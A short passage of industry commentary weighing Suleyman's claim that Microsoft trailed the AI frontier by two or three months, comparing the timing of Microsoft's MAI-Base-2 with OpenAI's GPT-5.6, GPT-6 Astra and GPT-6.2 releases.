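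Suleyman's December estimate that Microsoft was two or three months behind the frontier is somewhat optimistic for base models. Microsoft finished pre-training MAI-Base-2 in September, according to Ehsan, although Faisal gives 15 October, the date of the announcement. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models had gone on general sale through Amazon on 9 July, and OpenAI must have finished their base model some time earlier. By the time Microsoft caught up with that base model, OpenAI was selling GPT-6 Astra.

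The gap was longer for finished general-purpose models. Microsoft had a base model that matched GPT-5.6, but nearly five months after GPT-5.6 went on general sale, it had not released a reasoning model built on that base. OpenAI had meanwhile reached GPT-6.2, which Don't Worry About the Vase describes as a huge leap in pre-training over GPT-5.2, and had an even better model in-house.
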